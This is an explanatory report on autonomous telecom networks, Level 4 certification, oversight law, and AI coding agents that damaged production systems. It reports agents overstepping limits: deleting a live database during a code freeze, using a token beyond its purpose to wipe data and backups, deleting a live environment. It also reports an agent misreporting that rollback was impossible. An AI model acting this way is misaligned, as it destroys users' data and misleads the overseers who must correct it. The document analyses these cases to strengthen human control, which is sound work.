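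Five harmful commands in 16,511 is about one in 3,300. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would issue a harmful one roughly every three days. The search may have missed some harmful commands, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower on a live network with tighter permissions, since the agents in the test had full control of the machines.

Agents could also do harm while only looking for the fault. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt put the evidence needed for recovery at risk by opening a damaged database before copying its log of recent changes, which can make the database software discard the log. STRATUS lets its diagnostic agent work without saved states because reading isn't supposed to change anything, so a system like it would have to treat opening a damaged database as a change. It is safer for separate software to copy the failed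 system before the agent gets access, and to store the copy where the agent can't write.

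## Level 4 autonomous networks: what is deployed and what is required of it

Carriers already let AI agents adjust radio masts and repair some faults in live networks without waiting for an engineer. They rate their networks' autonomy from 0 to 5 on a scale drawn up by TM Forum, an association of carriers and their suppliers. A growing number announce that they have reached Level 4, the second highest. A Level 4 certificate covers only one job in one part of a network, and it is weak evidence that people could take that job back in an emergency.

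### Six levels, scored one job at a time

Telecoms Tech News (2026) explains that TM Forum scores five activities: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. A job's level rises as software takes over more of these activities. The examples here apply the levels to the small carrier that wants to keep the delay between Alder and Cedar under 15 milliseconds.

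| Level | Name | What happens when the delay rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | An engineer notices, finds the cause and types the commands |
| 1 | Assisted | She decides what to do and starts a script that does it |
| 2 | Partly autonomous | Software watches one part of the network and applies rules she has written |
| 3 | Conditionally autonomous | Software notices and analyses the problem, and she shares in the decision |
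| 4 | Highly autonomous | Software finds the cause, chooses a remedy and applies it; she still helps to set the goal |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Software also sets the goal, for every job in the network |

Level 4 applies only to "select scenarios". A scenario is one type of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio access network (RAN), the masts and equipment that connect phones. An operator can therefore hold a Level 4 certificate for one scenario and do nearly everything else at Level 2.

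Some people in the industry think this makes the label too easy to earn. Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet, which sells automation software, argued in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that automating a single function doesn't amount to Level 4. Under TM Forum's definition it can, but his criticism is fair when operators advertise Level 4 without saying which scenario it applies to.

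To get a certificate, an operator picks a scenario and assesses its own network with TM Forum's evaluation tool. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* lists the scenarios, which include managing faults in the core network, managing changes and saving energy. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* counts 45 carriers that have used the tool for at least one scenario since 2024. Bain is a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the tool. TM Forum then offers a second step, called Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation, in which it checks the operator's result.

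According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum reported in March 2026 that its evaluation tool was too subjective and too high-level, and that it was working on improvements. The validation service builds on that tool.

Levels also leave out how people and software hand work to each other. 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, has a similar framework that assigns each task to a person, to the system or to both. iTecSpec's copy of the text, *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, says that how the two work together depends on the scenario and that the framework does not address it. An engineer taking over from the software needs to know what it has already changed and whether it will stop making changes once she steps in.

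### NBN Co: an agent that watches the weather

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses radio to reach about 800,000 homes and businesses, mostly outside the cities. In some weather, layers of air bend the signals so that they travel much farther than they should and interfere with distant masts, an effect called atmospheric ducting. Customers notice only slower broadband.

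In June 2026 NBN Co received Australia's first Level 4 validation for a system that deals with this problem. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the software, describes its work in roughly this order:

1. An AI agent turns a goal set by people, such as a minimum speed for customers, into tasks.
2. It monitors the network and predicts where service will get worse.
3. It works out which customers the problem will affect and isolates the cause, which may lie in another part of the network.
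4. It generates possible remedies, compares them and applies one.
5. If the remedy fails, the system falls back to another arrangement or rolls the change back.

No person takes part "in the standard operational flow". Ericsson doesn't say which settings the agent may change or how it decides that a remedy has failed.

This is a sensible job to give an agent. Ducting can affect a large area quickly and then clear by itself, so an engineer might finish correcting for it after the weather had changed. The possible damage is also limited, because a bad radio setting slows or cuts off service for customers of some masts but would not normally break the connection behind the mast that engineers use to correct it. Rollback should also be easier than in most of a network, because radio settings have few lasting effects once reversed. However, the settings that worked before the ducting began may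 be wrong for the conditions an hour later, so the agent has to measure again after it rolls back.

TM Forum gave the system the highest option, A, in all eight capability areas it scored, for a result of 4.0. The assessment covered service assurance (keeping a service up to standard) for a single service on the fixed wireless network. Mitchell (2026), in *NBN Co wins TM Forum Level 4 for service assurance*, gives the same scope and describes the rollback as part of the normal workflow.

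Neither account mentions out-of-band access, a manual takeover or a drill. They also don't name the eight areas or the questions behind them, so an assessor may have asked about some of this. But nothing NBN Co or Ericsson has announced shows that engineers tried to stop the agent halfway through a repair, or to manage the masts while the agent was down. The automatic rollback depends on the agent detecting its own failure, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent misses the failure and people need to take over.

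The phrase about the standard flow also leaves it unclear how the agent would handle the hardest cases. For example, ducting might begin on the same evening that a cut fibre removes the measurements from fifty masts. The agent might treat the missing data as fifty more faults or as a sign of improvement. Telecoms Tech News recommends asking any operator with a Level 4 certificate what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does, but NBN Co has not published answers to these questions.

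The certificate also covers only a narrow part of the company's operations. In an undated interview published by Ericsson, an NBN executive named Kendall said autonomous networks as developed so far did not suit the company because most of what it runs is passive, meaning cables and other equipment with no power or software. Kendall was more interested in using measurements to send one repair truck where the company might have sent many.

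### How many operators have got this far?

The first Level 4 certificate, in Denmark, covered software that cut the energy needed to carry each gigabyte by about 5%, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. It had nothing to do with repairing faults, but later certificates come closer to recovery. In November 2026 the Malaysian operator DNB and Ericsson gained one for managing faults in the radio access network (RAN), according to TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026).

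TM Forum awards its certificates in batches at its events. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reports 35 certificates for 21 operator networks in November 2025, though Fierce Network gives 37. Telecoms Tech News reports 40 for 17 operators in June 2026, and TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports more than 35 in November 2026. If these batches don't overlap, the total for the year is about 110. Some certificates may be for levels below 4, since Fierce Network describes the first batch as marking progress towards Level 4.

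Surveys of whole companies give much lower levels, and nearly all of them come from organisations with something to sell or promote. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The consultancy Accenture, which Fierce Network also cites, found 79% of carriers at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum's report puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, a vendor, said that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. Vendors benefit from telling carriers that they are behind, but they also hear things that carriers don't say publicly.

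Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators that the research firm TeckNexus follows has removed the human reviewer from exceptions, the cases that automation can't handle. It adds that Level 4 doesn't require them to.

### Who still has to say yes

Deutsche Telekom has gone further with agents than most European carriers and has published more about how it controls them. Its RAN Guardian agent went live in Germany in November 2025. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that it carried out more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. According to an earlier announcement by Geelen, RAN Guardian uses three agents. The first searches public websites and social media for coming events and estimates crowd sizes. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the demand and monitors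 them during the event. The third moves capacity or changes settings, then records what it did.

In TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025), Ahmed Hafez, who is in charge of AI in Deutsche Telekom's networks, said that agents make most decisions themselves but, as a safeguard, can choose only from a finite set of safe actions. He said that people review the results and that "we can stop the AI at any point".

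A list like this is a strong control because it works even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. But an action that is safe at one site can be dangerous at a thousand, as Facebook and Optus found, so the list also needs a limit on how many sites an agent may change in an hour.

Deutsche Telekom plans to extend agents across the whole network. Its next system, MINDR, covers the core and the links between sites as well as the masts, and Geelen reported that the first versions would go into production later in 2026. A mistake in the core or the links could affect far more people than one at a Christmas market. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company is keeping human approval for critical changes.

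Human approval works only if the operator correctly identifies the critical changes, which Rogers's scoring formula failed to do. A carrier could repeat that mistake if it lets an agent, or a formula that learns from the agent's record, decide which changes need human approval. A fixed rule is cruder but safer. Under such a rule, a person must approve any change that affects routing filters, the login system or more than a set number of sites, however well earlier changes went.

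AT&T is more cautious about full autonomy. Its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that AI won't fully control network operations for years because complex failures still need people, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026). In an example from the company, agents examine an incident and prepare a repair, and an engineer reviews it before anything changes. The review slows repairs somewhat, but it also gives engineers a steady supply of faults to think about, which will matter for their skill.

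Other companies are aiming for operations centres with almost nobody in them. China Mobile and Huawei have built a "Dark NOC", a network operations centre that could in principle run with the lights off. It won a TM Forum award, and the award text, reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Real Change, Recognized*, credits the project with reaching Level 4 and reducing staff. Cathal Kennedy, Telenor's acting technology chief, told a London conference that his "pie-in-the-sky" goal was a network like an automated car factory that employs only 20 people. Roy Chua, an analyst, thought a nationwide network could achieve this within three years. Fierce Network's report adds the condition that people must always be able to change the network as well as watch it.

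A carrier with 20 employees would have only four or five on duty at any moment, because covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes at least four people working 40 hours each. They might have little to do on an ordinary night, but an outage like Optus's would leave them with more than 100 devices to restore at 14 sites. The carrier would need contractors who know its equipment, hold working credentials and can be reached by a phone that doesn't depend on the failed network.

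### The case that machines are safer than people

Operators have good reasons to want autonomous networks. Networks have grown faster than the staff who run them, and Telecoms Tech News notes that a carrier's equipment can produce more alarms in a day than a control room can usefully read. People also make mistakes that software wouldn't. A program that compared the routes before and after each change could have caught the deleted filter at Rogers in seconds, and it could check every change equally thoroughly at any hour.

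The size of this benefit is harder to estimate. Google estimates that automation and software checks could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages it considered. This is a better guide than its figure of 58% for outages caused by management operations, which include automated as well as manual work. A 13% gain is worthwhile for any large operator, but it is much smaller than the claim that human error causes most outages would suggest.

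Machines have a clearer advantage in repairing many small faults at once. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, T-Mobile's software made more than 30,000 antenna adjustments to cover for masts that had lost power. At one minute each, these would have taken one engineer more than 500 hours. No control room could have made them by hand while the storm lasted, and a rule requiring a person to approve each one would have left customers without service.

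Operators report other gains too:

| Operator | Reported result | What the software was dealing with |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 30% shorter repairs on average, and over 30% less staff time | Faults and complaints in its operations centres |
| Telkomsel, Indonesia | 6% shorter repairs; 12.6% less lost wireless traffic | A regional trial of fault prediction |
| Deutsche Telekom | Handling of major events cut from hours to about a minute | Crowds at known events |
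| T-Mobile | 68% of affected customers back within one hour, 98% within eight | Masts without power in a storm |

All of these are the companies' own figures. Fierce Network takes the first two from TM Forum's report, and Geelen works for Deutsche Telekom. The T-Mobile results come from the company through EconoTimes, which also found that T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, had given Reuters different figures of about 66% within an hour and 90% within eight. For every million customers cut off, the 98% figure would leave 20,000 still waiting after eight hours, while Saw's 90% would leave 100,000. T-Mobile also sent out generators, so the software can't account for the whole recovery under either set of figures.

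### What faster repairs can't prove

During Carnival in 2026, Deutsche Telekom's agent checked 611 masts near about 130 parades, and only five of the masts reached peak load. *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) reports similar work at the World Cup, where T-Mobile's AI made more than 11,000 capacity adjustments in 12 cities. This work benefits customers and shows that the agents can act often without causing obvious harm. But in both cases the network's core, DNS and management systems were working, so the agents never had to operate without them.

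The storm is the best evidence on large failures because it took out many sites at once. Reuters reported that most customers regained service before the power came back. But a storm knocks out masts and leaves the core working, so the software keeps running and can reach every mast that still has power. At Rogers the core itself failed, and an agent that depended on it would have lost access to the network, as the engineers did.

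A carrier's average repair time can improve while its worst outages get longer. Imagine a carrier with 1,000 faults a year, of which 999 take one hour to repair and one takes 26. Its average is 1.025 hours. Suppose automation then shortens the ordinary repairs by 30%, but the longest repair takes 52 hours because engineers have lost access to the network. The average falls to about 0.75 hours, so the carrier could truthfully report a 27% improvement even though its worst outage lasted twice as long.

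Measured in customer-hours, a small change in the chance of a large outage can matter as much as the time agents save on small faults. Rogers's outage left 12 million customers without service for 26 hours each, or 312 million customer-hours in total. Suppose a carrier of that size normally loses a million customer-hours a year to small faults (an invented figure, equal to five minutes per customer), and agents save 30% of them, or 300,000. If the same agents raised the yearly chance of a Rogers-sized outage by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 312,000 customer-hours, slightly more than they saved. Lowering that chance by the same amount would roughly double the benefit.

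The whole argument therefore depends on a change in risk too small for anyone to have measured. To show with 95% confidence that such outages happen less than once in a thousand years of operation, carriers would need about 3,000 years of combined experience without one, which would take the 17 operators in TM Forum's June batch 176 years to accumulate. Nobody can tell from the record whether agents make these outages more or less likely, but operators can find out in a single night's exercise whether their engineers could recover from one.

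Independent testing gives some reason for caution. EANTC, a network test laboratory, found that automatic setup of some services was ready for use but automatic troubleshooting needed more work. Its *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* described automatic optimisation as still experimental in most parts of a network, because mistakes could do harm and AI is hard to predict in situations outside its training. The page is undated, and agents have improved quickly, so these findings may be out of date. The difficulty with unfamiliar situations is greatest in rare, large failures, which give an agent few examples to learn from.

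### Duties with the force of law

Most of the rules that bind carriers apply regardless of who or what runs the network. Britain's Communications Act requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against anything that threatens a network's availability, and to prepare for failures. Regulations made in 2022 also require them to keep copies of the information they need to run the network normally, the kind of information Google's engineers had to rebuild in 2019. These duties apply whether a person, a script or an agent causes the damage.

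Ofcom, the British regulator, enforces its resilience rules with fines. In 2024 it fined BT £17.5 million over a failure of the emergency call service the previous summer, in which nearly 14,000 call attempts did not get through. A wrong setting caused the failure, and AI was not involved. BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and the staff didn't know the procedure. So a regulator can punish weak recovery as well as the original fault, but only after customers have suffered.

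The EU's NIS2 directive requires carriers and cloud companies to manage backups, plan for disaster recovery and, where appropriate, have secure emergency communications for their own staff. The communications requirement would cover the phones that Rogers's engineers lacked. Like the British rules, NIS2 lets operators decide how staff would take over a network from AI.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to overrule an agent. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They are also expected to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it.

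It is doubtful that this covers a network agent. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telephone and internet networks. But its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect equipment or people and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. An agent that adjusts antennas for a parade almost certainly falls outside this description. A lawyer could argue either way about an agent that manages a national core, because the Act's main definition also includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a core failure can stop emergency calls.

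Operators have time to argue about this before the duties apply. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the later date for this category is 2 December 2027.

### Advice, and the gap between the rules

The most specific text on access is Ofcom's resilience guidance of September 2024, which advises providers to make sure they can still manage their equipment when the main network has failed. In practice, this means out-of-band access. A provider may choose another method, but Ofcom takes the guidance into account when it judges whether a company has met its legal duties. In 2024, after the Optus outage, Australia's government agreed to a recommendation to require something similar.

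The main advice on AI itself is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and partners in several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies want people to stay responsible for decisions and the equipment to keep working if an AI system fails. They advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions. A carrier could apply all of this to its routers, but the guidance fits its power and cooling plant more directly.

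Set against the five things people need for a recovery, the texts cover some much better than others.

| What people need | Binding duty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | Only general duties to prepare for failure | Ofcom: management access that outlasts the main network |
| Authority over the agent | AI Act, if the agent is a safety component | CISA and partners, for operational technology |
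| Information about what it did | AI Act: automatic logs, with the same limit | CISA's 2024 guidance: central, protected logs |
| A working state to restore | British rules on copies; NIS2 on backups | CISA's 2024 guidance: central storage of configurations |
| Skill | AI Act: trained overseers, with the same limit | CISA and partners: training for staff who work with AI |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the best-drafted duty on overruling an agent, but it may not apply to networks. The clearest instruction on reaching a failed network comes from Ofcom, which did not write it with agents in mind. No text combines the two, so a carrier could have a stop button that satisfies Article 14 and a management network that satisfies Ofcom, and still be unable to use the button during an outage because doing so requires logging in through a server that the agent has disconnected.

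None of these texts sets a time within which people must be able to take over from an agent, or requires a test that removes the agent, the normal logins and the main network at the same time. They also don't specify what a carrier should do if its agent runs on another company's cloud and that cloud fails. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much freedom an operator can give an agent without being able to prove what the agent did and why. Good logs would partly address this concern, as long as engineers can read them during an outage.

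TM Forum could fill part of this gap sooner than a legislature. It already runs a validation that operators want to pass, and in March 2026 it agreed with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to validate Level 4 in live networks, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026). An on-site assessor could cut the agent off in the middle of a repair and ask the engineers on duty to find out what it had changed, keep it from reconnecting and restore the old settings through the emergency route. In a scenario as contained as NBN Co's, the test would put a few masts at risk for an hour. The certificate could then show how many minutes the recovery took, alongside the 4.0.

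## AI agents with production access: incidents and the argument over on-call work

People at some companies have already had to undo damage done by AI agents, without having rehearsed the recovery. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents with access to production deleted a customer database, the environment behind an Amazon cost-tracking tool, and the records of a car-rental booking service. These were software and data systems, not carrier networks, but the agents had the kind of access a network agent would need. In two of the three cases, people disagreed about whether the agent, its users or a supplier was to blame.

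### Replit: a rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had not realised that the test and live versions of the application shared one database, which the agent could change directly. During a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions.

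The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported both this claim and the successful rollback. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that covers database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Lemkin called the claim a lie, but missing documents could explain it without any intent to deceive. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

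There was little argument over blame. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and SaaStr accepted some responsibility for not knowing that the databases were the same. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent the missing documents and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. Replit's help page *Data recovery* now lists a recovery method for each kind of database, so a customer can check what is possible without asking the agent.

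### Amazon: who gave the agent its permissions?

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times story based on four people familiar with the matter, reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

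Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts agree on most of the facts. Amazon is right that a script with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro chose it. An engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live system in order to fix it. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which addresses both causes by giving a second person the chance to stop a bad plan before it reaches the live system.

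Amazon's statements about a second outage are harder to reconcile. It first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the other had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day after the story appeared, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper described how engineers spent the 13 hours, so outsiders can't tell whether they had to stop Kiro, rebuild the environment by hand or just wait.

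An agent can also contribute to an outage without permission to change anything. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that in one of them an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. The case matters for plans to use agents for diagnosis, such as Microsoft's, because an engineer under pressure may act on a wrong answer even if the agent has read-only access.

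### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, days to recover

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes booking software for car-rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The agent used a token, a kind of password for programs, that Crane had created for managing web addresses. Railway also accepted it for deleting live data, without asking for confirmation, and the live database was gone in nine seconds.

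The deletion also erased the backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

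Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate copies offsite for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by 30 April both companies said the data was back. Railway did not publish the time of the recovery.

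Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules had not stopped the agent, but he blamed Railway more. He wrote that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Railway replied that it offered narrower tokens, but admitted that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. It also admitted that deletions made on its website took effect after 48 hours, while those made through its older programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. This was probably the most useful fix, since it protects customers who choose the wrong token.

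### What an agent adds to an ordinary mistake

People and scripts have wiped live systems too, as Google's decommissioning program did. An agent makes three parts of the problem worse.

An AI agent with production access acts quickly and with valid credentials. Railway's servers handled the agent's deletion request like any request from a customer's own scripts, so intrusion detection would not have flagged it. If a person needs five minutes to notice trouble, an agent that sends one such command every nine seconds can send 33 before then. A 48-hour delay on deletions can prevent that damage, but a stop button can't, because nobody would press it until those commands had been sent.

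An agent's credentials may give it access to the backups. One command deleted both the live data and the backups that Crane could see. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, an opinion piece on network operations, recommends backing up a device before changing it and checking finished backups. Those backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them.

An agent may also misreport what people can undo. Lemkin's agent reported that his data was unrecoverable, and Railway's backups looked unavailable to Crane, although in both cases the data still existed. Such an error can lead people to rebuild from an old copy and perhaps overwrite data they could have recovered. The opposite error would be worse. If an agent wrongly reported that it could reverse a change, an engineer might approve a change she would otherwise have refused.

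### No confirmed carrier outage so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent taking down a carrier's network. Some headlines came close to reporting one in November, when banks had outages and the US National Security Agency lost its internal network for classified information, but the reports cited here don't describe an agent breaking a network. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank and agency sources blamed updates meant to protect against AI-assisted hackers. AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) says the month's outages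 were probably not connected.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that agents are safe on networks. Kiro's part in the December outage became public only two months later, after employees spoke to a newspaper. A carrier that quickly repaired an agent's mistake could truthfully describe it as a configuration error.

TM Forum warns that an agent at a carrier could have access to network configuration, customer data, billing and partners' systems. Restoring a router's settings would be easier than restoring PocketOS's booking database, because the settings fit in a small file that changes far less often. But a bad change to a carrier's core can cut off the people who need to reverse it, whereas Lemkin and Crane could still reach their suppliers over the internet.

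### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

In August 2026 two software engineers published opposing views on how much on-call work to give to agents. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies built on-call work around a shortage of human attention. They set alarms to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers, and so miss early signs of trouble. Agents now write much of the code, and it changes faster than people can investigate what broke. Tane therefore wants agents to run thousands of cheap checks, dismiss false alarms with reasons, investigate the real ones and fix what they can. They would page an engineer only for a "genuinely novel" problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea and stands to profit if readers agree.

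Lorin Hochstein, who writes the Surfing Complexity blog, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents would fix many incidents. He cites Ashby's Law, which says that a controller has to be more complex to handle a wider range of conditions. Agents are complex enough to handle a great many, but that complexity also makes them hard for people to understand. Hochstein expects that agents will one day meet an incident they can't solve, make it worse by trying, and bring people in late. Those people would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still making changes. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human.

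Tane predicted that most teams would not put agents first, but companies can already buy products that do. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes one from NeuBird AI that directs the response to an incident and calls people in when it needs their judgment. Some of NeuBird's customers had been getting millions of alerts a day, more than any team could read. NeuBird's president said the product could cut the rollout of a security patch from a week to seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. That speed is a doubtful selling point after November's outages, because a patch that reaches every machine in seconds leaves no time to see what it does to the first few.

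### What the cases say about the two predictions

| | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent fixing a fault? | No, it was building an application | Yes, according to an AWS employee | Only a credentials problem in a test environment |
| Did it consult a person before deleting? | No | Not as far as is known | No |
| Did it keep making changes after people told it to stop? | Yes, during the freeze | Unknown | No, one command did the damage |
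| What slowed recovery? | A false claim about rollback | Unknown | Missing backups and no answer from the host |

Tane and Hochstein both expect agents to handle routine trouble, but they disagree about whether an agent will recognise an incident it should hand over. The cases favour Hochstein. The agent at PocketOS guessed when it met an obstacle that a person could probably have cleared up in a minute. In the SREGym tests, no agent found both causes of any metastable failure, which is the kind of incident an agent ought to hand over.

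None of the three cases shows the long struggle between people and agents that Hochstein predicts, though Lemkin's experience during the freeze was a mild version of it. Older automation comes closer, since AWS's engineers had to switch off a failover system that kept removing healthy equipment, and Microsoft's had to stop health tests from restarting working servers. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, but the remark is general, and Abdelwahab's company has its own reasons to stress agents' faults. The cases also can't show how often agents succeed, because false alarms that agents correctly dismiss don't make the news.

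Many of the fixes in Tane's proposal would arrive as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects. This makes the proposal safer in one respect than its slogan suggests, because an agent restricted to pull requests could not have deleted Crane's database. But during an outage, this protection conflicts with the promise that engineers will sleep. If customers lose service at 2 a.m., either someone wakes up to approve the fix or the agent applies it alone, and an agent that can do so needs the permissions that worry Hochstein.

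Tane suggests that a team start with its noisiest alert, give an agent read-only access to the logs and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This takes little effort and can't break anything directly. But the test is too easy, because Tane recommends choosing an alert that everyone dismisses without reading. Such alerts are nearly always false alarms, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would score almost perfectly. A fairer test would include records of past outages and measure how often the agent dismissed a real outage.

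### A stop control the agent can't reach

Neither Tane nor Hochstein proposes a stop control or a limit on attempts, but their positions are compatible with both measures. Tane wants engineers to judge the agents' work and check the evidence, and Hochstein fears that people will arrive too late to make sense of it.

Lemkin's freeze and Crane's safety rules were both written instructions to the agent. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice and that the systems that carry out commands must enforce them. A carrier's stop control should therefore sit in its routers and controllers, or in a proxy in front of them, and the agent's login should not have permission to change it. Engineers should be able to use the control over the out-of-band network.

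Cancelling the agent's own login may not stop it. The agent at PocketOS used a token made for another purpose, which would have kept working. In an emergency, the engineer at the small carrier should therefore freeze automated changes to the affected routers from every login.

Stopping an agent halfway can do harm too. Suppose an agent is replacing the settings on 50 routers and has finished 30 when the on-call engineer stops it. If the old and new settings don't work together, the network may be worse off than it was before the change or would have been after it. She needs one command that lets the agent finish its current task but refuses new ones, for when it is merely getting in the way, and another that stops everything at once, for when each step does more damage. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to work out how quickly they could stop an agent. They can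 measure this in a drill.

### When to give up and call someone

In the same TechTarget article, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about the risk of repeated automatic repairs, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make the situation worse by building on it. STRATUS reverses its failed repairs, but each attempt still affects customers, so a limit on attempts is useful even for an agent that can undo them.

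An invented example shows how quickly failure should change an operator's mind. Suppose 95% of incidents are ordinary, and each attempt by the agent fixes one with a probability of 70%. The other 5% are hard, and the agent can never fix them. After k failed attempts, the probability that the incident is hard is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ᵏ).

| Failed attempts | Chance that the incident is hard | Chance that the next attempt works | Share of all incidents that get this far |
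|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | 37% | 44% | 14% |
| 3 | 66% | 24% | 8% |

With these numbers, an operator could page an engineer after the second failure and stop the agent after the third. This would wake someone for about one incident in seven. The formula treats the attempts as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood an ordinary fault will often fail again for the same reason, which is a reason to stop it sooner. The proxy should count attempts per incident, so that the count doesn't restart from zero when a second agent takes over.

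The engineer who answers the page needs to see what the agent has done. At both Replit and PocketOS the agent wrote an apology explaining its behaviour, and Crane called his agent's a confession. These explanations are poor evidence, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is correct. The proxy should record each command with its time, target and result, and keep the record where the agent can't edit it and engineers can read it during an outage. The record should list the commands that changed something separately from the thousands that only read data. The agent's reasons can go beside them, marked as its own account.

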